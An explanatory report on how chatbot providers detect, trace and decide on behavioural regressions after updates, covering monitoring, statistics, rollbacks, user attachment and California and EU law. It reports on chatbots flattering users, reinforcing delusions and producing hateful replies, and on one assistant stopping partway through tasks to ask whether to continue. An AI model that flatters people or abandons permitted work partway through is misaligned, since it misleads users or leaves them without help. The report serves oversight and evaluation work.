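In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that she and her colleagues "don't have complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improves the output. They first test whether Claude completes its tasks, and are adding tests for habits that users dislike, such as telling people to go to sleep or stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. One designated person has to approve every change to the system prompt, and older models keep the full version. Willison also quotes OpenAI as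 saying that shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its own coding tests, which is some independent evidence that a shorter prompt can help. A chatbot provider that shortened its prompt would still have to find out which of the deleted lines had been preventing harm.

### A monitoring system, step by step

To catch such faults sooner, a provider has to start before the release by giving a version number to every model, prompt and setting, and storing the complete text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds. Version-control tools can then show who changed which line and when. Outsiders can do some of this for Claude's chat prompts, which Anthropic has published going back to July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, had Claude Code turn them into a version history to compare successive prompts.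 Anthropic doesn't publish the Claude Code prompt in this way.

The provider then logs which versions produced each turn, along with the reasoning setting and any experiment the user was in. One entry per conversation isn't enough, because the chatbot may change twice during the three weeks that the user with the distant sister is writing to it.

Live behaviour also shifts when the provider has changed nothing, so the provider needs a holdout group that stays on the old version. Without one, the provider may be unable to explain a trend, such as the rise in potentially disempowering conversations that Sharma and colleagues saw in 2025. The provider should assign people rather than single messages to the group, because otherwise one conversation could mix both versions.

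Everyone else receives the update in stages. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a new prompt for 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours while monitoring response times, errors and user feedback, and reverting immediately if they get worse. This works well for catching a broken feature, but detecting slow failures requires the longer-lasting holdout group. After the April faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, a waiting period for changes that might reduce quality, and a broad set of tests on each model for every edit to Claude Code's prompt. It also promised to have more of its staff use the public version.

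An overall rate can move just because the mix of conversations has changed, so results need to be split by type of use. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an AI judge found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships made up 12% of these conversations, which implies a rate of about 6.8% in the rest. If that share doubled to 24%, overall sycophancy would rise from 9% to about 11% with no change in Claude's behavior.

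Conversation length also matters, because longer conversations give the user more chances to push back. The same study found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% of the others. The provider can record the turn at which each failure occurs and compare the old and new versions separately for short and long conversations.

Finally, people read a sample of conversations. Some should come from those an AI judge has flagged, and others should be chosen at random within each type of use, since a judge flags only what its instructions describe. In its work on forecasting misbehaviour, OpenAI reruns the same graders after a release and checks whether the release has introduced any important kind of misbehaviour missing from its list. Even a careful system misses some conversations. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business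 accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, that sample will contain too few conversations about those subjects.

### Studying conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and many would object to an employee reading their conversations. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a system that describes groups of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups those that are close together. A model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad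 group such as "writing" to one as specific as help with a dark comedy.

Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final descriptions. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

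This makes Clio useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used it in October 2024 after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A provider could run a similar analysis on users of the old and new versions and look for groups that have grown or appeared.

Grouping can also reveal a judge's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. When Sharma and colleagues searched for users who treated Claude as their master, some of the groups instead contained users who ordered Claude to call them "Master", and a count alone would not have separated the two.

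The privacy protections make Clio worse at finding rare failures. If an update badly harms six people in six different ways, their conversations may never form a group large enough to keep. The researchers acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This finds more failures, but users' privacy then depends on the company's access rules.

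### How definitions change the count

A provider also has to decide what it is counting. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of problem:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, because a user is counted after sending just one such message among many ordinary ones. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. A provider that switched definitions between releases could report a large improvement or deterioration that the update did not cause.

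Experts don't fully agree on how to judge the replies either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in such conversations reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Newer figures from other researchers can't fill the gap, because they measure different things. Anthropic's 9% for sycophancy in spring 2026 is a share of whole conversations in which people asked for guidance. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbots' messages, but they used a different definition and studied people whom chatbots had reportedly harmed. Whenever a provider revises a definition, it should also apply the new one to stored conversations from the old version, and compare only results that use the same wording and judge.

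### The rare-event problem

Suppose a chatbot has 1.3 million conversations a week, and 1 in 1,300 contains a severe failure, a rate borrowed from the Claude study. An AI judge catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations. Then an update doubles the number of failures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures flagged | 950 | 1,900 |
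| Good conversations flagged | 12,990 | 12,980 |
| Total flags | 13,940 | 14,880 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6.8% | 12.8% |

Before the update, only about 7% of the flags are correct, because good conversations are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the failures. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases.

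The severe failures have doubled, but total flags have risen by less than 7%. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large with so many conversations, but a small change in the judge's error rate easily could. If the new version's warmer tone raised the judge's rate of false flags from 1% to 1.1%, that would add about 1,300 flags, more than the 940 from the doubling. A provider that watched only the total might ignore a real regression or reverse a harmless update.

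Human review recovers most of the lost information. If people check 500 randomly chosen flags from each version, they can expect to confirm about 34 failures before the update and 64 after it, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Multiplying the share of flags confirmed by the total number of flags for each version gives an estimate of how many failures the judge caught.

A second, stricter judge can reduce the number of flagged conversations left to read. If it confirms 90% of the real failures and only 5% of the false flags, about 1,500 flags remain before the update and 2,360 after it, a rise of 57%. In practice the gain will probably be smaller, since both models may well wrongly flag the same conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that their screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Missing the rest makes the measured rate too low, but it distorts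 a comparison only if the screen misses a larger share from one version than from the other.

Failures that the judge misses are harder to find. In the example, about 50 are spread among nearly 1.29 million unflagged conversations, so someone who read 10,000 of these at random would probably find none. It is more practical to give the judge known failures, written by experts or taken from earlier incidents, and count how many it catches in each version's style.

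### What complaints can reveal

Anthropic credits its users with making the diagnosis possible, especially those who sent reports from inside the program or published specific examples that engineers could reproduce. A complaint like "Claude got worse" is a reason to investigate, but a specific one like "Claude forgets its plan after I come back from lunch" also helps engineers know where to look.

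InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had started doing less research before editing and that its reasoning had become shallower. This is consistent with lower effort and deleted reasoning, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported. InfoQ also describes a user who claimed that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. This is only one person's claim, but a provider with a log of the exact prompt text could check it in minutes.

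Chatbot users run informal tests too. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Users had noticed sycophancy by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, asking Claude or Gemini the same question, and comparing successive versions of ChatGPT. A provider could turn several of these methods into regression tests.

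Users' memories of dates are less reliable. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May were too agreeable, but OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering version in April. The researchers chose posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, on a forum that attracts people with strong opinions about ChatGPT. Neither their data nor the complaints a provider receives can be used to measure how common the problem is.

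A provider can group complaints by symptom and attach the logged versions and settings to each one. For each version, it should count the people who report a symptom, not their posts, and divide by the number of people using that version. A jump in this rate that begins with a release and occurs mainly among its users deserves investigation. A jump that begins with a news story and is just as large among people who still have the old version probably reflects the publicity. Complaints, like ratings, will still be a poor guide to slow failures.

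### Tracing the cause

Once a regression seems real, comparing groups of users can narrow down the cause. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin mentions this way when it found them concentrated in one personality. A similar comparison was possible in Claude Code in April 2026. Users who moved to Opus 4.7 on release day got a new model and the length limits in the prompt together, while those who stayed on Opus 4.6 got only the limits. A decline among those who stayed would have pointed to the prompt. Because users choose their model, each group also has to be compared with its own earlier results.

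Another possibility is that people have started using the chatbot differently. Replaying recorded conversations can distinguish this from a change in the model. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from when it was in use and from when the earlier GPT-5.2 was. The model and test set-up were the same, so any differences had to come from the conversations. Rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 in the most affected category. A provider can run the old and new versions of its chatbot on both sets of conversations. If both versions misbehave more on the recent set, the update is probably not the main cause.

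The provider can also restore one component at a time, such as the old prompt with the new model, for a random part of its users. Continued complaints don't prove that the reversed change was harmless, because another fault may be causing them. After Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, the deletion bug remained for three more days, and people affected by it would have seen little improvement. Restoring everything at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is better for users in an emergency, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

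### Why removing one line at a time can mislead

Ablation is the usual way to find which line of a system prompt caused a regression. The provider runs the same test cases with the complete prompt and with a copy that leaves out one line, then repeats this for each line. If there are fewer failures without a line, that line probably contributed to them. xAI used this method to find the instructions behind Grok's hateful replies.

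It works well when each line has its own separate effect, but lines can also interact. Suppose an update added line A, "keep answers under 100 words", and line B, "leave out anything the user didn't ask for". The failure is a missing safety warning, and these are two invented sets of results:

| Lines in the prompt | Either line is enough | Harmful only together |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12% | 12% |
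| A only | 12% | 4% |
| B only | 12% | 4% |
| Neither | 4% | 4% |

If line A or line B alone is enough to cause the failure, removing only one leaves the rate at 12%. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore suggest that neither line is responsible, even though they have tripled the failure rate. The provider would discover their effect only by removing both.

If the two lines do harm only together, ablation finds both but attributes the whole 8-point increase to each. Tests before release can miss the problem if the provider adds each new line alone to the old prompt, because both lines pass and the failures appear only after release. Anthropic wrote that the length limits damaged coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so something like this may have happened in Claude Code.

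The size of an interaction is the effect of adding B when A is present, minus its effect when A is absent:

interaction = (f_AB − f_A) − (f_B − f_0)

Here f_AB is the failure rate with both lines, f_A and f_B are the rates with only one, and f_0 is the rate with neither. The result is 0 if the lines act separately. It is −8 points in the column where either line is enough and +8 points where the lines cause harm only together. Because the formula combines four measured rates instead of two, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes about four times as many conversations in total.

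Testing every combination of new lines quickly becomes impractical, since an update with ten lines has 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. Including each line at random in half of the test runs takes less testing. With 4,000 runs, each of the four combinations for a pair (both lines, either one alone, or neither) appears about 1,000 times, and the same runs serve for all 45 pairs. The provider can do something similar in a staged release by assigning two changes to users independently. If each change goes to a random 10% of a million users, about 10,000 people receive both.

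A line can also interact with text that the provider didn't write. The contradictions Anthropic found in its transcripts came partly from users' own instructions, and a chatbot's prompt also has to work with saved memories and personal preferences. Ablations on new, empty accounts would miss such conflicts. A line's effect may also depend on the task. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reports that additions to a prompt changed data formatting, the use of cited sources and instruction following in different directions. A line that looks harmless in one set of tests may therefore still have caused a complaint about something else.

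## When should a change be held back or reversed, and who can check?

A provider often has to decide whether to release a change or roll it back before it knows what caused a problem, or even whether the problem is real. The decision is especially hard when users like the new version and experienced testers don't, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

### When ratings and testers disagree

Users and testers can both be right, because ratings measure whether people liked an answer, while testers judge whether the chatbot behaved well. Testers can also be mistaken, because they know the old voice so well that any new one may feel wrong. A provider can learn more by asking testers to mark the replies that bother them, without telling them which version wrote each one. If the marked replies share a fault, such as agreeing too quickly, a paired test can measure it.

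When the harm is rare, the evidence may stay unclear even after such a test. Suppose the invented "warmer and more concise" edit raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 82%, in an A/B test large enough to rule out chance. The provider also runs 400 long simulated conversations about family conflict and distress with each version. The old version fails severely in 4 and the new one in 9. If the versions were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one runs from about 0.6 to 10, so the edit may have done anything from reducing failures by about a third to increasing them tenfold.

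A launch-blocking threshold is a limit that the provider sets before the test, so that nobody can move it after seeing good ratings. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavioural problems would be such a threshold if it included numbers. The wording of the threshold matters as much as the number. Suppose a test finds no statistically significant rise in harm but can't rule out a doubling. The edit would pass a rule that blocks only significant rises, but fail a rule that blocks any update unless the test rules out a doubling. The first rule also rewards providers for running small tests, which rarely find anything significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a provider would need about 2,300 conversations per version.

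A provider can instead weigh the expected harm against the benefit. Suppose the chatbot has 1.3 million conversations a week, of which 1,000 fail severely, and the provider thinks there is a 40% chance that the edit will double the number of severe failures. The expected harm is then 400 extra severe failures a week. If the people who leave ratings are typical, users will also like 26,000 more conversations a week. Releasing the edit makes sense only if one severe failure matters less than 65 better-liked conversations, which few people would accept if the failures include encouraging self-harm.

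The weakness of this method is that the 40% is a guess. A manager keen to launch could choose 1%, and each failure would then have to outweigh 2,600 pleased users to stop the release. The edit also benefits different people from those it harms. But unlike a threshold, weighing accounts for the harm of waiting. If the same update corrected dangerous medical advice, holding it back would hurt people too. In this example, waiting only means that users go without slightly more pleasant answers for a few weeks, so the provider should hold the edit and run the larger test.

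A named person with the power to stop a release can use evidence that the totals leave out. She might read the nine failed conversations and find that in seven of them the chatbot never suggests another reason for the sister's silence, while none of the old version's four failures have this fault. That would be a good reason to stop the release, but people can see patterns in small samples that aren't real, so she should check new conversations for the same fault. Her judgement may vary between releases, and she works under the same commercial pressure as everyone else. It would help if her pay didn't depend on the number of daily users, and if she could stop a release that passed the threshold but couldn't approve one that failed it.

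Thresholds are most useful for a few severe harms, and they should be worded so that uncertain results count against the change. Milder effects, such as lost formatting or shorter explanations, are better weighed against the change's benefits. Even a good threshold will sometimes block an update that is safe in practice. For example, a strict rule would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, when simulated conversations showed a significant regression on self-harm but live experiments did not.

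### What a reversal costs

After a release, a provider can act on weaker evidence if the change is easy to reverse. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Monitoring errors can cause such an increase, and OpenAI didn't report how many flags were correct. Reversing the update was still reasonable, because a change in answer length was a small thing to give up and few users could have come to rely on it so soon.

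A rollback becomes more disruptive with time, because developers may have adapted their products to the new version and users may have grown attached to it. It also removes the update's improvements along with its faults, and it takes time to carry out. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), OpenAI had restored the old GPT-4o for free users while it was still working on the paid version.

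### Grief over earlier personalities

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research on users' attachment to chatbots by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app. The posts came from the 30 days before and the 30 days after a major update to each product. They classified each post's tone and main emotion, and noted any explicit mention of loss or mental health.

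| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Removal of erotic roleplay | Replacement of GPT-4o by the cooler GPT-5 |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also increased. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

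These figures describe forum posts, and a few upset people can write many of them. De Freitas also expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person. The researchers measured language and did not diagnose anyone. Some of the anger about GPT-5 was also unrelated to grief. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the update disrupted some people's work and took away their choice of model. The separate rise in posts about loss is therefore better evidence of attachment than the rise in negative posts.

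OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, and Sam Altman called its sudden removal a mistake. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that 0.1% of users still used it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to weekly users, of whom there were about 800 million in October 2025, the number would be nearer 800,000.

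Some users begged Altman to keep the model, and others tried to rebuild it through the API. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o movement and found reactions like grief for a dead friend, according to The Decoder. People who post under a hashtag created to save a model are bound to be unusually attached to it, so we can't tell from the study how common such grief is.

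Even a small group of grieving users is a good reason for a careful transition. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, argue that no platform has deliberately designed how a chatbot should end, so users get no closure. A provider can give notice, explain what will change, and let people use both versions for a while. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3, 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5, and 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o, whose users had already protested once.

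Users' attachment to an old version doesn't show that it was safe. The Princeton audit found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions far more than GPT-5 did, and some users presumably valued GPT-4o for the same validation. A provider that rolled back changes based on public sentiment would also have reversed the Replika update, which followed an Italian regulator's concerns about risks to minors.

Users' attachment to a chatbot does not show that it harmed them. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But in interviews with 18 users of AI companions, many said they were already lonely, grieving or going through a breakup when they turned to the apps. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient,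 but leaves them vulnerable to the company's later actions.

Platformer argues that users deserve several months' notice before a provider withdraws a model, unless the model risks catastrophic harm. This exception is too narrow. A provider that knew its chatbot was encouraging a few people's delusions and left it running for months would be responsible for further harm, even if that harm was not a catastrophe for society. The provider could instead withdraw the model quickly, tell users why, and try to keep the harmless parts of its style in the replacement.

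### Why did ChatGPT start swearing?

In August 2026 many users noticed that ChatGPT was swearing more. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reports that the chatbot used the f-word to describe an anime character's behaviour. The writer had used "God damn" earlier in the conversation but nothing stronger. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a report by Business Insider, describes another user's recipe with an expletive in the line about sliced green onions.

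The swearing began around the time OpenAI changed the default model for free users from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna. In its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised more reliable facts and, from the larger model, Sol, more focused answers, but did not mention swearing. OpenAI declined to comment to Business Insider.

OpenAI might have meant to make the new model's language more relaxed, or the model might have been copying its users. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* favours the second explanation and cites the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT avoids profanity by default but may infer from context that a user would accept it. One user told Business Insider that the chatbot had begun to mirror her own "profanity-laced style". But a rule that permits swearing doesn't explain why swearing increased in August. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August,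 but its summary of the changes doesn't mention profanity.

The swearing could also be a side effect of training. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes a count by the evaluation company Vals, which found more swearing in models trained after July 2026. Of 102 models, 88 never swore. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, suspects that companies are training models on harder tasks, so the models get stuck more often and reproduce the language of frustrated people. This makes a training side effect more plausible, but it doesn't explain an expletive in a recipe, because almost all the swearing Vals found was in the models' reasoning, which users rarely see.

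An outsider with access to both models could send them the same polite prompts from new accounts and count the swear words. If Luna swore more, the new model would be a likely cause, but if it swore only after the user did, mirroring would be more likely. Only OpenAI's records could show whether it intended the change.

### What outsiders can verify

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published an early comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions through the API. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

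The results didn't show that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, though many readers took them as proof of it. Much of the June version's code failed only because the model had added formatting marks around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first draft had tested only prime numbers. The March version had called nearly every number prime and the June version nearly every number composite, so the model might have been guessing both times. The comparison showed that behaviour had changed a great deal in three months, but not why, or whether OpenAI had intended it.

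Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI had kept both dated versions available. Outsiders have several other ways to check an update, and each reveals something different:

| Check | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | When and why the provider made an announced change | The exact change, and effects the provider missed or left out |
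| Published system prompts | Which lines the provider edited | Changes to the weights, and text that other software adds |
| Fixed model versions | Whether answers to the same prompts have changed | The cause, and changes elsewhere in the product |
| Independent audits | Whether the provider's records support its claims | Anything outside the auditor's access, and later updates |

Release notes are the hardest to check, though they are the easiest to produce. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The announcement gave no scores or test sizes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests would have detected a modest rise. Release notes can also be incomplete. In late August 2026, OpenAI's list of model releases still had no entry for the switch to Luna, although the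 company had announced it elsewhere.

Outsiders can test the effect of removing parts of a published prompt, but only if the published text includes anything that other software adds, as other software did to Grok's prompt in July 2025. Fixed model versions in the API are better for measuring changes in the model itself, but less useful for checking ChatGPT, which behaves differently. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model was at first available only through the API.

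An auditor with access to both versions, the full prompts and the test results could check a claim like the one about GPT-5's sycophancy. In September 2026, California passed two laws that support such work. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But providers change their chatbots so often that an auditor who tested only the current version once a year would miss most updates, so providers have to keep the old versions and their logs.

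### The case against full disclosure

Companies have reasons to keep some of this information secret. A detailed prompt or reward signal can take months of testing to develop, and a competitor could copy it in minutes. People trying to manipulate the chatbot could read the exact wording of a safety rule and write requests that get around it. If a provider published every test question, developers could train models to answer those questions without improving anything else. Disclosure also takes staff time, which small companies find harder to spare.

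The arguments for secrecy are weaker for system prompts than for other material. People often extract the prompts anyway, so secrecy gives them only limited protection, and publishing them lets outsiders notice a harmful line. Anthropic already publishes its chat prompts. Providers have a stronger reason to keep the details of their abuse detection secret, because publishing those would help attackers, and ordinary users would learn little from them about their chatbot's personality.

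A reasonable compromise is for the company to publish the date of every behavioural change, the products it affects, its intended effect and any known regressions. Auditors could see the full prompts, reward signals and tests under a duty of confidentiality. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but would no longer depend only on the company's account.

### Legal duties after an update

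California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). They must also maintain and publish procedures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and to direct users to crisis helplines. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is an AI (Bass, Berry & Sims). Operators must begin reporting annually to the state in July 2027.

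These requirements in SB 243 do not include a duty to compare versions before an update. But the operator must keep its crisis procedures working, so an edit that stopped the chatbot from referring people to helplines could put the operator in breach.

A newer law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, deals with updates directly. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

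National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. This definition probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika, but the law excludes customer service bots and some educational and workplace chatbots. Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that allow children to use their chatbots.

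Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, these operators must assess the risks to children and document how they will reduce them. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent certain behaviour towards children, including disproportionate flattery and encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot. A sycophantic update like the one to GPT-4o could therefore expose its operator to legal action. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over some breaches, including a failure to take measures against flattery, but not over a missing risk assessment alone.

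The law also requires an independent child safety audit by January 2029, or before the first public release if that is later. Operators must then repeat it every two years, and before any substantial modification that a risk assessment finds would increase the risk to children.

Whether a change requires an assessment under the bill depends on what counts as a substantial modification. According to GovBuddy's summary, the assessment covers the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", which is broad enough to include a system prompt. But an operator that considers a new line in the prompt minor may never assess it. Even an operator that tests the line first could misjudge its effects, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's length limits.

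Industry groups objected that SB 1119 was too prescriptive, overlapped with SB 243 and imposed disproportionate costs on startups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Assessing every small edit at length would be expensive. Running a short automatic test on each edit, with a full assessment if the test finds a change, would cost less than that and catch more than relying on the operator's intuition about which edits to assess.

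In September 2025, as part of an inquiry into companion chatbots, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The companies must answer, but the orders don't require them to run any particular test or hold back an update.

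The European Union's AI Act covers far more companies. Anyone who provides a chatbot in the EU must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Providers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

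These duties continue after an update, so a provider can't rely on documentation written before it retrained a model. But the documentation goes to regulators, and the systemic risks are large-scale, so a change of tone would rarely raise them. The Act does not specifically require a provider to compare a general chatbot's old and new personalities before each edit, or to publish the results.
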